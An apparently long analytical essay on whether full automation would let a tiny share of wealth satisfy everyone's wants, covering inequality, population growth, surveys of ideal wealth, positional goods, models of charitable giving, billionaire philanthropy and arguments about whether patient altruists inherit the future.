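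If people can't rely on wages, their incomes will depend on what they own and what those in power choose to give them. Ownership is very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% own 54% of the shares held by American households, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help produce computers or robots.

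In the past, the rich could not keep getting richer relative to everyone else just by saving. As they accumulated machines, each machine earned less and the workers who used it earned more. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of wells in a desert. If the owners all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this limit on inequality, because machines that don't need workers stay valuable as they multiply. Nearly everything would then belong to those who started richest, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved most and invested for the fastest long-run growth, which means taking risks but not so many that they go bust.

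Work has also let people who start with little catch up with people who start with a lot, because money does not reliably buy talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far outpaced it. However, anyone who can pay for the hardware could copy an AI engineer, so money would buy results directly, and talented people without money would have little to sell.

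The same would be true of countries. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and making better use of their workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or stop once labour is no longer scarce. I think this is the weakest point in the case that sharing would be cheap. Shulman's argument from existing redistribution works best for citizens of states that own a lot of machines or resources, because governments redistribute mostly to their own people. A poor country with little capital would depend on foreigners' generosity or on treaties, such as those Shulman has in mind to give every state a share of the resources in space.

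Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They think democracies would find redistribution easier than they do today, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. The main obstacle is that investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. If machines return 100% a year and one country raises its tax, investors who send all their new money to another country will have twice as much capital there by the end of the first year. The country with the lowest tax might soon outgrow all the others combined.

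This also assumes that voters keep their power. A government that no longer needs its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers has fewer practical reasons to treat them well. Shulman thinks that dictatorships could go very badly for this reason, although a right to emigrate would protect some people. Trammell and Patel reply that citizens might keep some influence because they could cause damage, for example with engineered viruses. A reader commenting on their essay points out that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have a reason to control its population more tightly.

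Critics have attacked other parts of the essay. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) tries to separate questions he thinks the essay conflates, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic debates about AI rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions.

One such assumption is that property law will survive. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises a reply by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it contradictory to suppose that AI dominates everything while today's property rights stay in place. The comment beneath the essay goes further, predicting that AI systems will end up owning the capital because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do. Optimists can't take much comfort from either objection,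 because the Windfall Clause, public funds and dividends all need working courts and tax offices, and if AI systems owned nearly everything, premise 1 would probably have failed too.

Thompson also expects people to invent new kinds of valuable work, as they did after machines replaced most farm labour. That would help, but earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do, while full automation by definition would leave none.

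### Could a growing population use up the plenty?

The discussion so far has treated population size as fixed. If the population grows as fast as output, people on average get no richer, however large the economy becomes. In a 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that through most of history population kept pace with production and most people lived near subsistence, with just enough to survive and raise children. For the last few centuries production has grown faster than population. Hanson expects this to be temporary, which is why he has called the present a "dream time."

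He argues partly from physical limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A population that keeps doubling at regular intervals will eventually outgrow the resources within it. A billionfold rise in wealth is enough for only thirty doublings, which take 750 years if the population doubles every 25 years.

Hanson argues that this danger remains even though birth rates are falling in most of the world, because the groups who want many children will make up more and more of the population. If such a group began as one person in a million and doubled every 25 years while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, it would be as large as the rest of humanity after about 500 years.

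Digital people could compress these centuries into decades or less. A digital person would be a mind that runs on a computer, perhaps a detailed copy of a human brain, and making another would take only the time needed to build the hardware. If the number of digital people doubled every year, thirty doublings would take thirty years. In the world Hanson explored in *The Age of Em* (2016), copies compete for work until their wage barely covers the cost of running one more. How much each person has therefore depends on whether the minds that do the work are themselves people. The million watts per human in Shulman's energy estimate could run 50,000 artificial assistants for each human, or it could support 50,000 digital people at 20 watts each, with no power left over.

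Whether population growth would impoverish everyone depends on who has to support the new people. If those who have children or make copies must support them from their own wealth, people who don't multiply can stay rich. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the future to belong to patient savers rather than large families if nobody redistributes wealth. But if governments cap inequality, they think it could belong to those with the highest birth rates.

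If people can copy themselves, dividends become a problematic way to share wealth at low cost. An equal payment to every person rewards whoever makes the most copies, and each copy reduces everyone else's payment. Equal votes would make the problem worse, since the copies could vote to keep the payments going.

Societies could prevent this by limiting copying, or by requiring anyone who creates a person to give that person enough to live on permanently. They could also divide a fixed number of shares among the people alive at the start and let families pass them on, so that newcomers would draw only on their own family's shares. That would protect families who have few children, but a child born into a large family could inherit almost nothing. Any of these rules would have to apply nearly everywhere, because a single place that allowed unlimited copying could fill up with new people and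 compete with everyone else for resources in space.

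## What would it cost to give people what they now want, and which wants would remain?

Giving people what they want is cheap only if most of them want a moderate amount, and economics textbooks usually teach that human wants have no limit. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno tested that claim on about 8,000 people in 33 countries. They asked participants to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and to say how much money they would want in it. The money came as a hypothetical lottery prize. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that people might ask for less if they pictured getting rich through long hours or crime. Participants chose one of eight lotteries with equal odds and prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

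In every country, only a minority of people chose $100 billion, the amount anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen. The share ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, and that few people chose $1 billion but more chose $100 billion. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that in 86% of the countries most people wanted about $10 million or less. Most Americans, by contrast, wanted roughly $100 million or more.

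The majority's choice is odd in that the $100 billion ticket had the same odds as the $10 million one, and winners could have given away any money they didn't want. People who chose less may have seen a huge fortune as a burden, or thought they were being asked how much they would need. Either way, they were probably thinking about their own lives, so their answers are better evidence about personal wants than about altruistic ones. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would spend it on social problems, but most still planned to spend it on themselves.

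Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked about things other than money. They surveyed 2,392 people from nine places, including China, Peru, Russia and the United States, in a first study and about 6,000 people from 27 countries in a second. Participants rated their ideal levels of happiness, health, freedom, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). The average answers were mostly between 70 and 80, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. On average, participants wanted to live to 90. When they were asked to imagine a magic pill that would keep them young forever, the median answer was still only 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130. People in countries with strong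 Buddhist, Hindu or Taoist traditions wanted less of everything for themselves.

A score out of 100 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the maximum would be like. Someone who wants 75% of the greatest possible happiness may want far more than anyone has now. The answers about lifespan are clearer because they are in years, and they are modest. But a healthy, youthful person of 119 might well want another year, and then another. IQ is a relative measure with an average of 100, so not everyone can score 130, though everyone could in principle have the abilities that earn a 130 today.

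### The cost of ten million dollars each

If everyone received the $10 million that would satisfy most people in most of these countries and earned 5% a year on it, each person could spend $500,000 a year without reducing the original sum. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $14,500 for each of 8.3 billion people. Paying everyone $500,000 a year would take about $4,150 trillion, or 35 times current output, so output would have to double about five times.

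| Sum for each person | Yearly income at 5% | Multiple of current world output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 35 | 5.1 |
| $100 million | $5 million | 350 | 8.4 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 350,000 | 18.4 |

If the population stays the same, five doublings take about 140 years at 2.5% growth, 21 years at 18% and 14 years at 30%. These figures assume that people consume everything the economy produces. If half of output went into new machines and public services, it would take one more doubling. If people spent down their money instead of living on the interest, it would take one fewer. Quartz reports such a calculation from Bain and Bongiorno's study, in which a 38-year-old who lives to 78 gets $25,000 a year from $1 million.

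The $10 million therefore looks affordable even on fairly cautious growth forecasts, provided the income reaches everyone. But output figures may be a poor guide to living standards over such a long period. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with hardly any change in measured growth.

A more basic problem is that each participant imagined winning alone. Someone with $10 million today can hire a cook and a nanny and buy a house by the sea because most other people don't have $10 million. If everyone had it, robots might do the cooking, but there would be no more coastline. And if everyone had $100 billion, nobody could be the richest person in the world, though being the richest may have been part of the top prize's appeal.

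### When one essential thing is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, estimates that productivity has risen about a hundredfold since the days of peasant farming, or between six and seven doublings. Because poverty persists despite this increase, he doubts that a universal basic income would end it.

Yudkowsky uses "poverty" to mean a life of desperate scrabbling, in which people work 60 hours a week for bosses who abuse them because they can't afford to leave. His friends object that poor people in rich countries own more clothes than a medieval merchant did, and carry phones that no emperor could have bought. He answers with an imaginary country, Anoxistan, where everyone has free food and a 1,000-square-metre apartment, but the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide and breathable oxygen is expensive. Its poorest citizens work 60 hours a week to afford enough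 oxygen. More shirts or rooms wouldn't help them, just as free air doesn't make anyone on Earth rich. People are poor if they lack even one necessity, however much they have of everything else.

He suspects that some force keeps pushing people back into this condition, but admits he doesn't understand it. Part of the explanation may be that whoever controls the scarce necessity can raise its price. He thinks that if every janitor in San Francisco received a basic income, landlords would raise rents by nearly the same amount.

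Some of the history is more encouraging than Yudkowsky allows. Americans work fewer hours than they did in 1950 (about 1,760 a year, down from about 2,000), and dealing with rude customers is a smaller hardship than black lung. The best reply for the long run is that employers who have machines for every job have no reason to make anyone work 60 hours. Full automation would also make many of today's scarce essentials cheaper, because nursing, teaching and building are expensive mainly because of the labour they take. But it wouldn't create land in crowded cities or permission to build on it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't affect the figure of $500,000 a year, but it is a reason to doubt what that money would buy. A society that let one essential stay scarce could be very rich on average and still have desperate people in it.

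### Wanting more than others have

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because they want to rise above their neighbours. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs so fully that they would rather do other things than earn more. But he conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

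Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work about 15 hours a week. Rich countries have become several times richer since he wrote, but people there still work longer than that. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Relative needs could also explain it, since people who want to keep up with their neighbours have to work as long as their neighbours do.

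In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch named the goods that serve such needs "positional goods". Examples include a top job in an organisation and a house in the best part of town. Another economist, Robert Frank, showed that some goods are more positional than others by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. Most would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others get six than two weeks where others get one. Abundance could therefore satisfy the want for leisure much more easily than the want for a large house.

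In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects such comparisons to matter more as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. He and Kristóf Madarász found in experiments that people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. He and Graelin Mandel later had people bid for art prints, and found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to one made with AI, apparently because people assume that a machine could always make another. Imas concludes that rich societies will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, therapy and handmade clothes.

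These experiments show that exclusivity can raise what people will pay, but not how much it hurts to go without. A person may bid more for a rare print without being unhappy that she doesn't own one.

Philip Trammell disagrees with Imas about how much of the economy human work will keep. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he points out that many other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. He adds "contest goods", such as lawyers, armies, marketing and beauty products, whose value depends on how much one side has relative to the other. If two companies in a lawsuit each spend a thousand times more, neither gains an advantage. Past some point, more legal spending is useless because the evidence decides the case, but in a war that the larger force always wins, each side always has a reason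 to add more forces.

People find substitutes for scarce things when the incentive is strong. Trammell gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940. It makes up less than a fifth today because other firms kept inventing new drinks. The Mona Lisa may be worth $900 million, which is less than *The Da Vinci Code* earned in cinemas. Even rank has partial substitutes, since a society with more clubs, sports and hobbies has more first places to win. A million hobbies would still leave only one first place for every 8,300 people, though many people would be content to be good among their friends.

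The fixed supply of rank matters less to the abundance argument than the resources people might spend competing for it. Abundance can't create more top positions, but it doesn't remove any either, so a rich world need not be worse than today's in this respect. The competition does threaten premise 4, which depends on the rich running out of things to buy for themselves. Trammell thinks that much future status competition will be over who owns the most productive assets, or simply over wealth, and a billionaire who wants to be the richest has no surplus to give away. Frank's remedy is a tax that rises steeply with consumption. If every competitor has to spend half as much, their ranking stays the same and society can use the money for something else.

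### Do wants grow with income?

Wants could also grow as people get richer, even if they don't compare themselves with their neighbours. The main evidence comes from American surveys between 1975 and 1991. People saw a list of ten desirable things, such as a second car, nice clothes, travel and a holiday home, and said which they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin found that people wanted about two more items than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

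Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed with Easterlin and his colleagues. They object that the earlier analysis used selected groups of respondents and sometimes used education in place of income, although the surveys recorded income. When they included all 11,865 respondents, people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and about a third of the sample had none.

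A list of ten items can't settle the question, because a rich person who owns nine of them can report at most one unmet want, even if she also wants a yacht. Bain and Bongiorno therefore looked at broader questions in the same surveys and found that only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. The share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so this attitude can change. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says journals resisted the reanalysis and one editor rejected it, arguing that hardly any economist believes wants are literally insatiable.

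Aspirations that rise with income can still be met if they rise more slowly than income does. Suppose someone earning $50,000 a year says she would need $100,000, and that this figure rises by 0.6% whenever her income rises by 1%. When she earns $100,000, she will say she needs about $152,000, but at about $283,000 her income will match the amount she says she needs. If the figure instead rose by 1% for each 1% rise in income, she would always want twice what she had. If the reanalysis is right that unmet wants shrink with income, most people are closer to the case where aspirations rise more slowly. But it compares richer and poorer people at the same time, so it can't show what happens when a whole society gets richer and new products appear.

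### Goods that do not exist yet

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell considers how new products affect satiation. He imagines economists in the Golden Horde, a medieval Mongol kingdom whose people, for simplicity, consume only horses. These economists would have found that extra horses add less and less to wellbeing, and that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could have been with only horses, however many, because new products have raised the ceiling.

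His model divides a person's spending, *C*, evenly over a range of products, *L*, which are different enough that more of one can't make up for the lack of another:

U = L × ((C/L)^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η)

When η is above 1, the ceiling on utility is now L/(η − 1), so doubling the range of products doubles the ceiling. With η = 2, a person who spends 100 has a utility of 0.99 if the range is 1 and 1.96 if it is 2. Only products that do something new raise the ceiling. A loaf twice the size doesn't, because people could already buy two loaves.

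The model could also explain why estimates of η based on saving tend to be lower than those based on risk. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of products by 1%. Spending per product then grows by only 1%, so people have more reason to save than they would without new products. An economist who estimated η from saving but ignored new products would get half the true value. If the measured η is 1, the true η could therefore be 2, which would mean people are already fairly close to the most that today's products can give them.

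This supports premise 2, read as a claim about what people want now, but weakens the budget mechanism in premise 4. In a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell warns that standard models overstate how much growth will shift people from consumption to other goods. If there is always something new to buy, an extra dollar spent on oneself keeps more of its value, so people have to be richer before they would rather help others. Some future products could absorb almost any fortune. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell suggests extra years of life and changes to the brain that let it hold more wellbeing at once.

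An optimist can answer that nobody suffers from lacking a product that doesn't exist. A Mongol herder didn't want a smartphone, and its invention centuries later did him no harm. Many new products would also be cheap to copy once someone had designed them. Trammell regards the model as good news because it allows economic growth to keep improving people's lives without limit, instead of improving them only slightly more before reaching a maximum.

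### Wants about other people

Some wants depend on what another person freely does. A man may want a particular woman to love him when she doesn't, and making them both a thousand times richer won't change that. Parents may want their grown children to visit or to keep the family's faith. Money can buy attention and obedience, but it won't satisfy parents who want their children to do these things willingly.

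Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships are what will be left to people when machines can do everything else. But abundance could make company harder to get. The day will still have 24 hours, and as Trammell notes, spending time with another person means giving up whatever else one could have done with it. An evening with a friend is about as enjoyable as it ever was, while the alternatives keep improving. He cites a 2026 argument by Yanagimoto that these better alternatives are a large part of why people have fewer children than they used to, even where the state helps with the expense. However, people without jobs would have far more free time, and most wants for company are compatible, since lonely people can be matched with each other. Artificial companions might satisfy people who want to feel loved, but not someone who wants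 a particular person to love her.

Political and religious wants can contradict each other. If one citizen wants everyone to live under religious law and her neighbour wants a secular state, no amount of wealth can give them both what they want. Hornsey and colleagues also asked about ideal levels of morality and equality of opportunity in society, and found no differences between cultures. But two people who both want a very moral society may disagree about what it would forbid.

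Wealth can ease some of these conflicts by making separation affordable. If land and buildings were cheap enough, people who want to live among fellow believers could found their own towns, and those who disliked the rules could move away. This would not help someone who thinks eating meat or having an abortion is wrong and wants it to stop everywhere. Trammell counts religious and political persuasion among his contest goods, along with armies, so richer opponents might spend more on opposing each other. An optimist can reasonably argue that a good society should refuse some of these wants, such as the wish to control how strangers worship, but the people who hold them would still not have what they want.

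## Do people give more away as they grow richer?

The budget mechanism in premise 4 implies that even someone who cares only slightly about strangers will spend most of her money on them once she is rich enough. This assumes that the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly when she spends on others than when she spends on herself. For example, the thousandth malaria net she buys may protect a child as well as the first. Whether she gives this much depends on what she wants, and three simple models give very different answers.

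### Three ways to spend a fortune

Let *c* be what a person spends on herself in a year and *g* what she gives to others. Suppose her utility is

u = ln c + kg

Suppose a person who spends *c* dollars on herself gains 1/*c* in utility from spending another dollar on herself, and a constant *k* from each dollar she gives to others. The value of spending on herself falls as she spends more, so she keeps everything until *c* reaches 1/*k* and gives away every dollar above that. Forethought uses a utility function of this type to represent the argument.

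We can call this person a threshold giver. If k is one-millionth, she keeps the first million dollars of her yearly income and gives away the rest. She gives nothing if she earns $50,000 a year, because a dollar of her own then matters 20 times as much to her as a dollar for others. If she earns $100 million, she gives away 99% of it. Someone ten times less altruistic would keep the first $10 million, but would still give away 99% of an income of $1 billion.

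A fixed-share giver has a different utility function:

u = (1 − s) ln c + s ln g

The value she gets from an extra dollar of giving falls as fast as the value she gets from an extra dollar of her own consumption. This might be because she enjoys having given, or because she cares about a cause that soon has enough money. She does best when (1 − s)/c = s/g, where *c* is her consumption and *g* is her giving, so she gives a share *s* of her income however rich she is. If *s* is 2%, she gives $1,000 out of $50,000 and $2 million out of $100 million.

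Many people may fall between these two. Suppose the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.26 for a person's own consumption, as Layard and colleagues estimated, but 1 for her giving. As she grows richer, her giving then grows only slightly faster than her own consumption, so the share she gives rises slowly.

The last model adds a selfish want that never fades. Let *z* be spending on this want:

u = ln c + mz + kg, with m greater than k

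This person, a collector, buys ordinary comforts until *c* reaches 1/m and then spends every further dollar on *z*. She gives nothing away, even if m exceeds k by only 1%. Forethought suggests that *z* might be extra years of bliss, if she thinks 2,000 years twice as good as 1,000, or more blissful copies of herself, or more shrines to her own image. Positional goods can work the same way, for example if she wants more galaxy-sized artworks than her rival has.

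The table shows the share of income each person gives. The threshold giver keeps the first $1 million, and the fixed-share and in-between givers both give 2% at an income of $50,000.

| Yearly income | Threshold giver | In-between giver | Fixed-share giver | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| $1 million | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| $100 million | 99% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| $10 billion | 99.99% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

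A collector could easily be mistaken for a threshold giver today. Nobody can yet buy copies of himself or another thousand years of life, so a rich collector who has run out of things to buy might give most of his money away, then stop as soon as such things go on sale.

### What billionaires give

Billionaires are the best available test, because they are already thousands of times richer than most people. The median billionaire has about $2 billion, according to *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026). A 5% return on that is $100 million a year, or about 7,000 times world output per person.

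Nobody keeps a full record of what billionaires give, so Forethought estimated their giving from that of a larger group. People worth more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If they also made a quarter of the gifts, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. Billionaires' total wealth was about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, which they could give away without reducing their wealth, and $50 billion is about 6% of it.

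Newer figures change the result only a little. Forbes counted $20.1 trillion of billionaire wealth in its 2026 list (Bernama, *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428*, 2026), while Imberg and Shaban counted $15.1 trillion for 2025. There is no new worldwide figure for giving, but Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026) report that the 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 after inflation. The last row of the table shows the result if billionaires everywhere increased their giving by as much.

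| Estimate | Wealth | Income at 5% | Giving | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's original | $16 trillion | $800 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
| Imberg and Shaban's wealth count | $15.1 trillion | $755 billion | $50 billion | 7% |
| Forbes wealth count | $20.1 trillion | $1,005 billion | $50 billion | 5% |
| Forbes wealth count, giving up 35% | $20.1 trillion | $1,005 billion | $67.5 billion | 7% |

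*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, by Balkir, Saez and colleagues, found from tax records that the 400 richest Americans gave away 0.6% of their wealth, or 11% of their economic income, each year from 2018 to 2020. That share of wealth is about twice what Forethought's figures imply for billionaires worldwide. Rich Americans may be unusually generous, or Forethought's estimate may be too low. The two percentages imply an income of about 5.5% of wealth, so Forethought's assumed return looks reasonable.

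Both 6% and 11% are far below 99%, so billionaires as a group look more like fixed-share givers than threshold givers. Two facts complicate this reading.

Billionaires save most of their income, and Forethought guesses that gifts make up 20 to 50% of what they do spend. They could still give away what they save later. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reports that only nine of the 256 signers had done so, and that the original American signers had become 166% richer after inflation. But most signers haven't broken the promise, because they can still keep it in their wills.

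Gifts at death could be very large. Imberg and Shaban put the average age of billionaires at 71 and expect them to pass on $6.6 trillion over the next decade. If half of this went to charity, charities would receive $330 billion a year, more than six times Forethought's estimate of current giving. But all Americans together left only $62 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Imberg and Shaban expect spouses and children to inherit a sizeable share of the $6.6 trillion.

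The average also doesn't show how much billionaires differ. MacKenzie Scott has given as a threshold giver would, donating about $7 billion in 2025 and $26.2 billion over five years (Quartz, 2026). At the other extreme, about a quarter of Giving Pledge signers have known donations of less than $1 million in ten years. An average of 6% could come from a few people who give away all their income and many who give nothing. In that case, making everyone a million times richer would leave the average at 6%.

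### What everyone else gives

Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, including about $394 billion from individuals (Fortune, 2026). Total giving was about 2% of national income, based on a description of $15.1 trillion as nearly half of the American economy (Gioino, 2026, *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*). That share has stayed near 2% since the 1970s, although income per person has more than doubled.

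We would expect a constant share from fixed-share givers. But it is weaker evidence than it seems about a world of extreme plenty, because few Americans would have passed a threshold of $1 million a year either in 1975 or today. One person could also combine the two patterns, giving 2% out of habit or religious duty while having a weak concern for strangers that affects her spending only once she is very rich. Private gifts also leave out what people would pay for jointly, through taxes, to achieve shared aims.

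Studies comparing richer and poorer people disagree about whether the rich give away a smaller share of their income, a larger one, or about the same. *Agentic appeals increase charitable giving in an affluent sample of donors* reviews these studies and suggests that the wording of charities' appeals matters, since wealthier people tend to think of themselves as independent and in control, and the usual appeals may not suit them. If so, the share that someone gives depends partly on how they are asked, and *s* and *k* are less fixed than the models assume. Forethought interprets the evidence as showing that wealth and the share given are almost unrelated, and may even be negatively related within rich countries.

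*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. Half had to post about their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, but the two groups were similarly generous.

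These results support the optimist much more than the 2% of national income that Americans give. But according to Big Think, participants had to spend the money within three months and could not save or invest any of it, as billionaires do with most of their income. They had also applied through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, whose followers may be more generous than most people. The spending counted as having "benefited others" also included dinners and holidays that the participants shared.

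The experiment's gift raised yearly income by about 10% for participants from rich countries and by about 125% for those from poorer ones, yet the two groups spent similar shares on others. This fits the fixed-share model. Participants from rich countries did give significantly more to charity, which suggests that as people get richer, they may direct more of their giving beyond friends and family, even if the total share they give stays the same.

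In another experiment, people promised more money to charity when the prize was larger, but a smaller share of it. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, entered 516 people in lotteries with prizes of €5, €100 or €1,000 and asked them to commit part of the prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. People still promised about 20% of the €1,000 prize. About as many people promised half at every prize level, but no one promised everything when the prize was large.

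A falling share is the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. But €1,000 was only about a month's pay for people of the participants' age, so winning it would not have made anyone rich. The experiment shows that people who give away a whole €5 prize may not do the same with a fortune, but it doesn't show what they would do if they were already rich.

Giving a fixed 2% would be enough to support the weaker conclusion, that the future will be good. If output grew a thousandfold, 2% of it would be 20 times everything the world produces today, which could pay for a lot of help for people and animals that markets neglect. But the strong form of premise 4 requires most of the surplus to go to the best causes, so threshold givers would have to own most of the wealth. Few rich people today behave like threshold givers.

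### Will patient people inherit the future?

Christiano's argument that selection favours patience doesn't depend on people becoming more generous as they get richer.

Christiano thinks many people misunderstand natural selection when they fear that competition will reward selfishness until no empathy is left. Whatever someone wants the distant future to be like, they first need to survive, gather resources and defend them. A person who wants a universe full of happy people therefore has as much reason to compete as someone who wants a universe full of their own copies. People who want comfort now fall behind because they spend resources that others invest.

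He gives examples from finance, family life and politics. Patient investors end up with more money. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Politicians who care about how the country will look in a century will use their power to shape it, while others use theirs to win today's disputes. If a patient group started with 1% of all wealth and its wealth grew by 5% a year while everyone else's grew by 4%, the group would own half of all wealth after about 480 years.

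Christiano thinks this has not happened already because animals act on immediate drives and rarely plan for distant results, and because humans pass on their values badly. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, and a foundation that outlives its founder must hire staff whose values gradually change it. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles if people could build successors that plan far ahead and keep the values they start with.

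If Christiano is right, the low rate of giving among billionaires is less discouraging, since a patient altruist would give little now to give more later. But a collector would save too, and Forethought makes the similar point that someone can be very patient and still want the long-run future for himself or for a misguided ideology. Forethought also warns that if people make the most important decisions about the future soon after advanced AI arrives, and those decisions last, a slight advantage in saving won't have centuries to compound.

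Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes each step of Christiano's argument. He uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how competing groups grow or shrink:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

In the replicator equation, *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is how fast the group spreads its values, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads its values faster than average. Crawford starts with people who care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values. If they make up 1% of the population and spread their values at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else, they reach 10% within five years and 60% within ten.

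He then adds fanatics, such as religious extremists or ultranationalists, who also care about the distant future but want something very different from it. They start at 0.2% of the population and have a rate of 1.8. Christiano's altruists now peak at just over 20%, by which time the fanatics already make up about half of the population. By the twentieth year, the altruists are back to about 1%.

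Crawford made up these rates to show what could happen, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns surging, each with a rate of 2 during its surge and 0.8 otherwise. Altruists with a steady rate of 1.5 eventually outnumber them, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. So Christiano's argument can still hold if there are fanatics, as long as their successes are brief.

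A group can also have power out of proportion to its size. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. Crawford thinks altruists could even lose out to people who care only about the near term, because people who worry about the distant future know that a drastic act could have terrible consequences and that they might later reject the values behind it, so they have more reason to be cautious. People who don't think about the distant future can still shape it. One of Crawford's examples is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

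This caution matters if a few bold decisions determine the future, but much less if influence comes from slowly accumulating wealth, since saving is not a drastic act. A more serious problem for Christiano is that competition among patient people doesn't favour the benevolent ones. He therefore also has to claim that most people's long-run wishes are fairly good, which he offers as an impression drawn mainly from academics and intellectuals.

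Crawford adds that altruists could fail even if they had all the power. They might not manage to give AI systems their own values, or might succeed and later regret those values. He thinks there is no principled way to put a probability on whether the future will be good.

### What could altruists do with 1%?

Christiano's claim that altruists could produce most of the world's value with 1% of its resources is true only if they produce more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else.

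That is possible on Christiano's view that twice as many happy people are twice as good. A collector who fills a galaxy with shrines to himself creates almost no happy people, while an altruist could fill the same galaxy with happy people. But many people who aren't trying to improve the world will still create happy lives because they want children, thriving communities or company. The more such people there are, the harder it is for altruists to reach a ratio of 99 to 1.

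The same leverage could make a small number of fanatics very dangerous. If 1% of resources can produce most of the good in the world, fanatics with 1% might produce a great deal of suffering. Crawford argues that the future can go badly in far more ways than it can go well, so any substantial influence for fanatics should lower our confidence in a good future.

Even if altruists produce most of the value in the world, the world may still be far less good than it could be. Suppose altruists use their 1% of resources perfectly, everyone else's resources are 99 times less productive, and value increases in proportion to resources. Altruists would achieve 1% of the best possible total, and everyone else would add another 1%. Altruists would produce half of all the value, but the world would be only 2% as good as it could have been.

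## Do people in richer societies hold more tolerant values?

In the second mechanism in premise 4, people who grow up secure come to hold postmaterialist values and become more tolerant. This could matter even if the rich give little away, since people can leave a neighbour alone without giving anything up. The theory comes mainly from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who set it out in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) and kept testing it for the rest of his career.

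### Scarcity and upbringing

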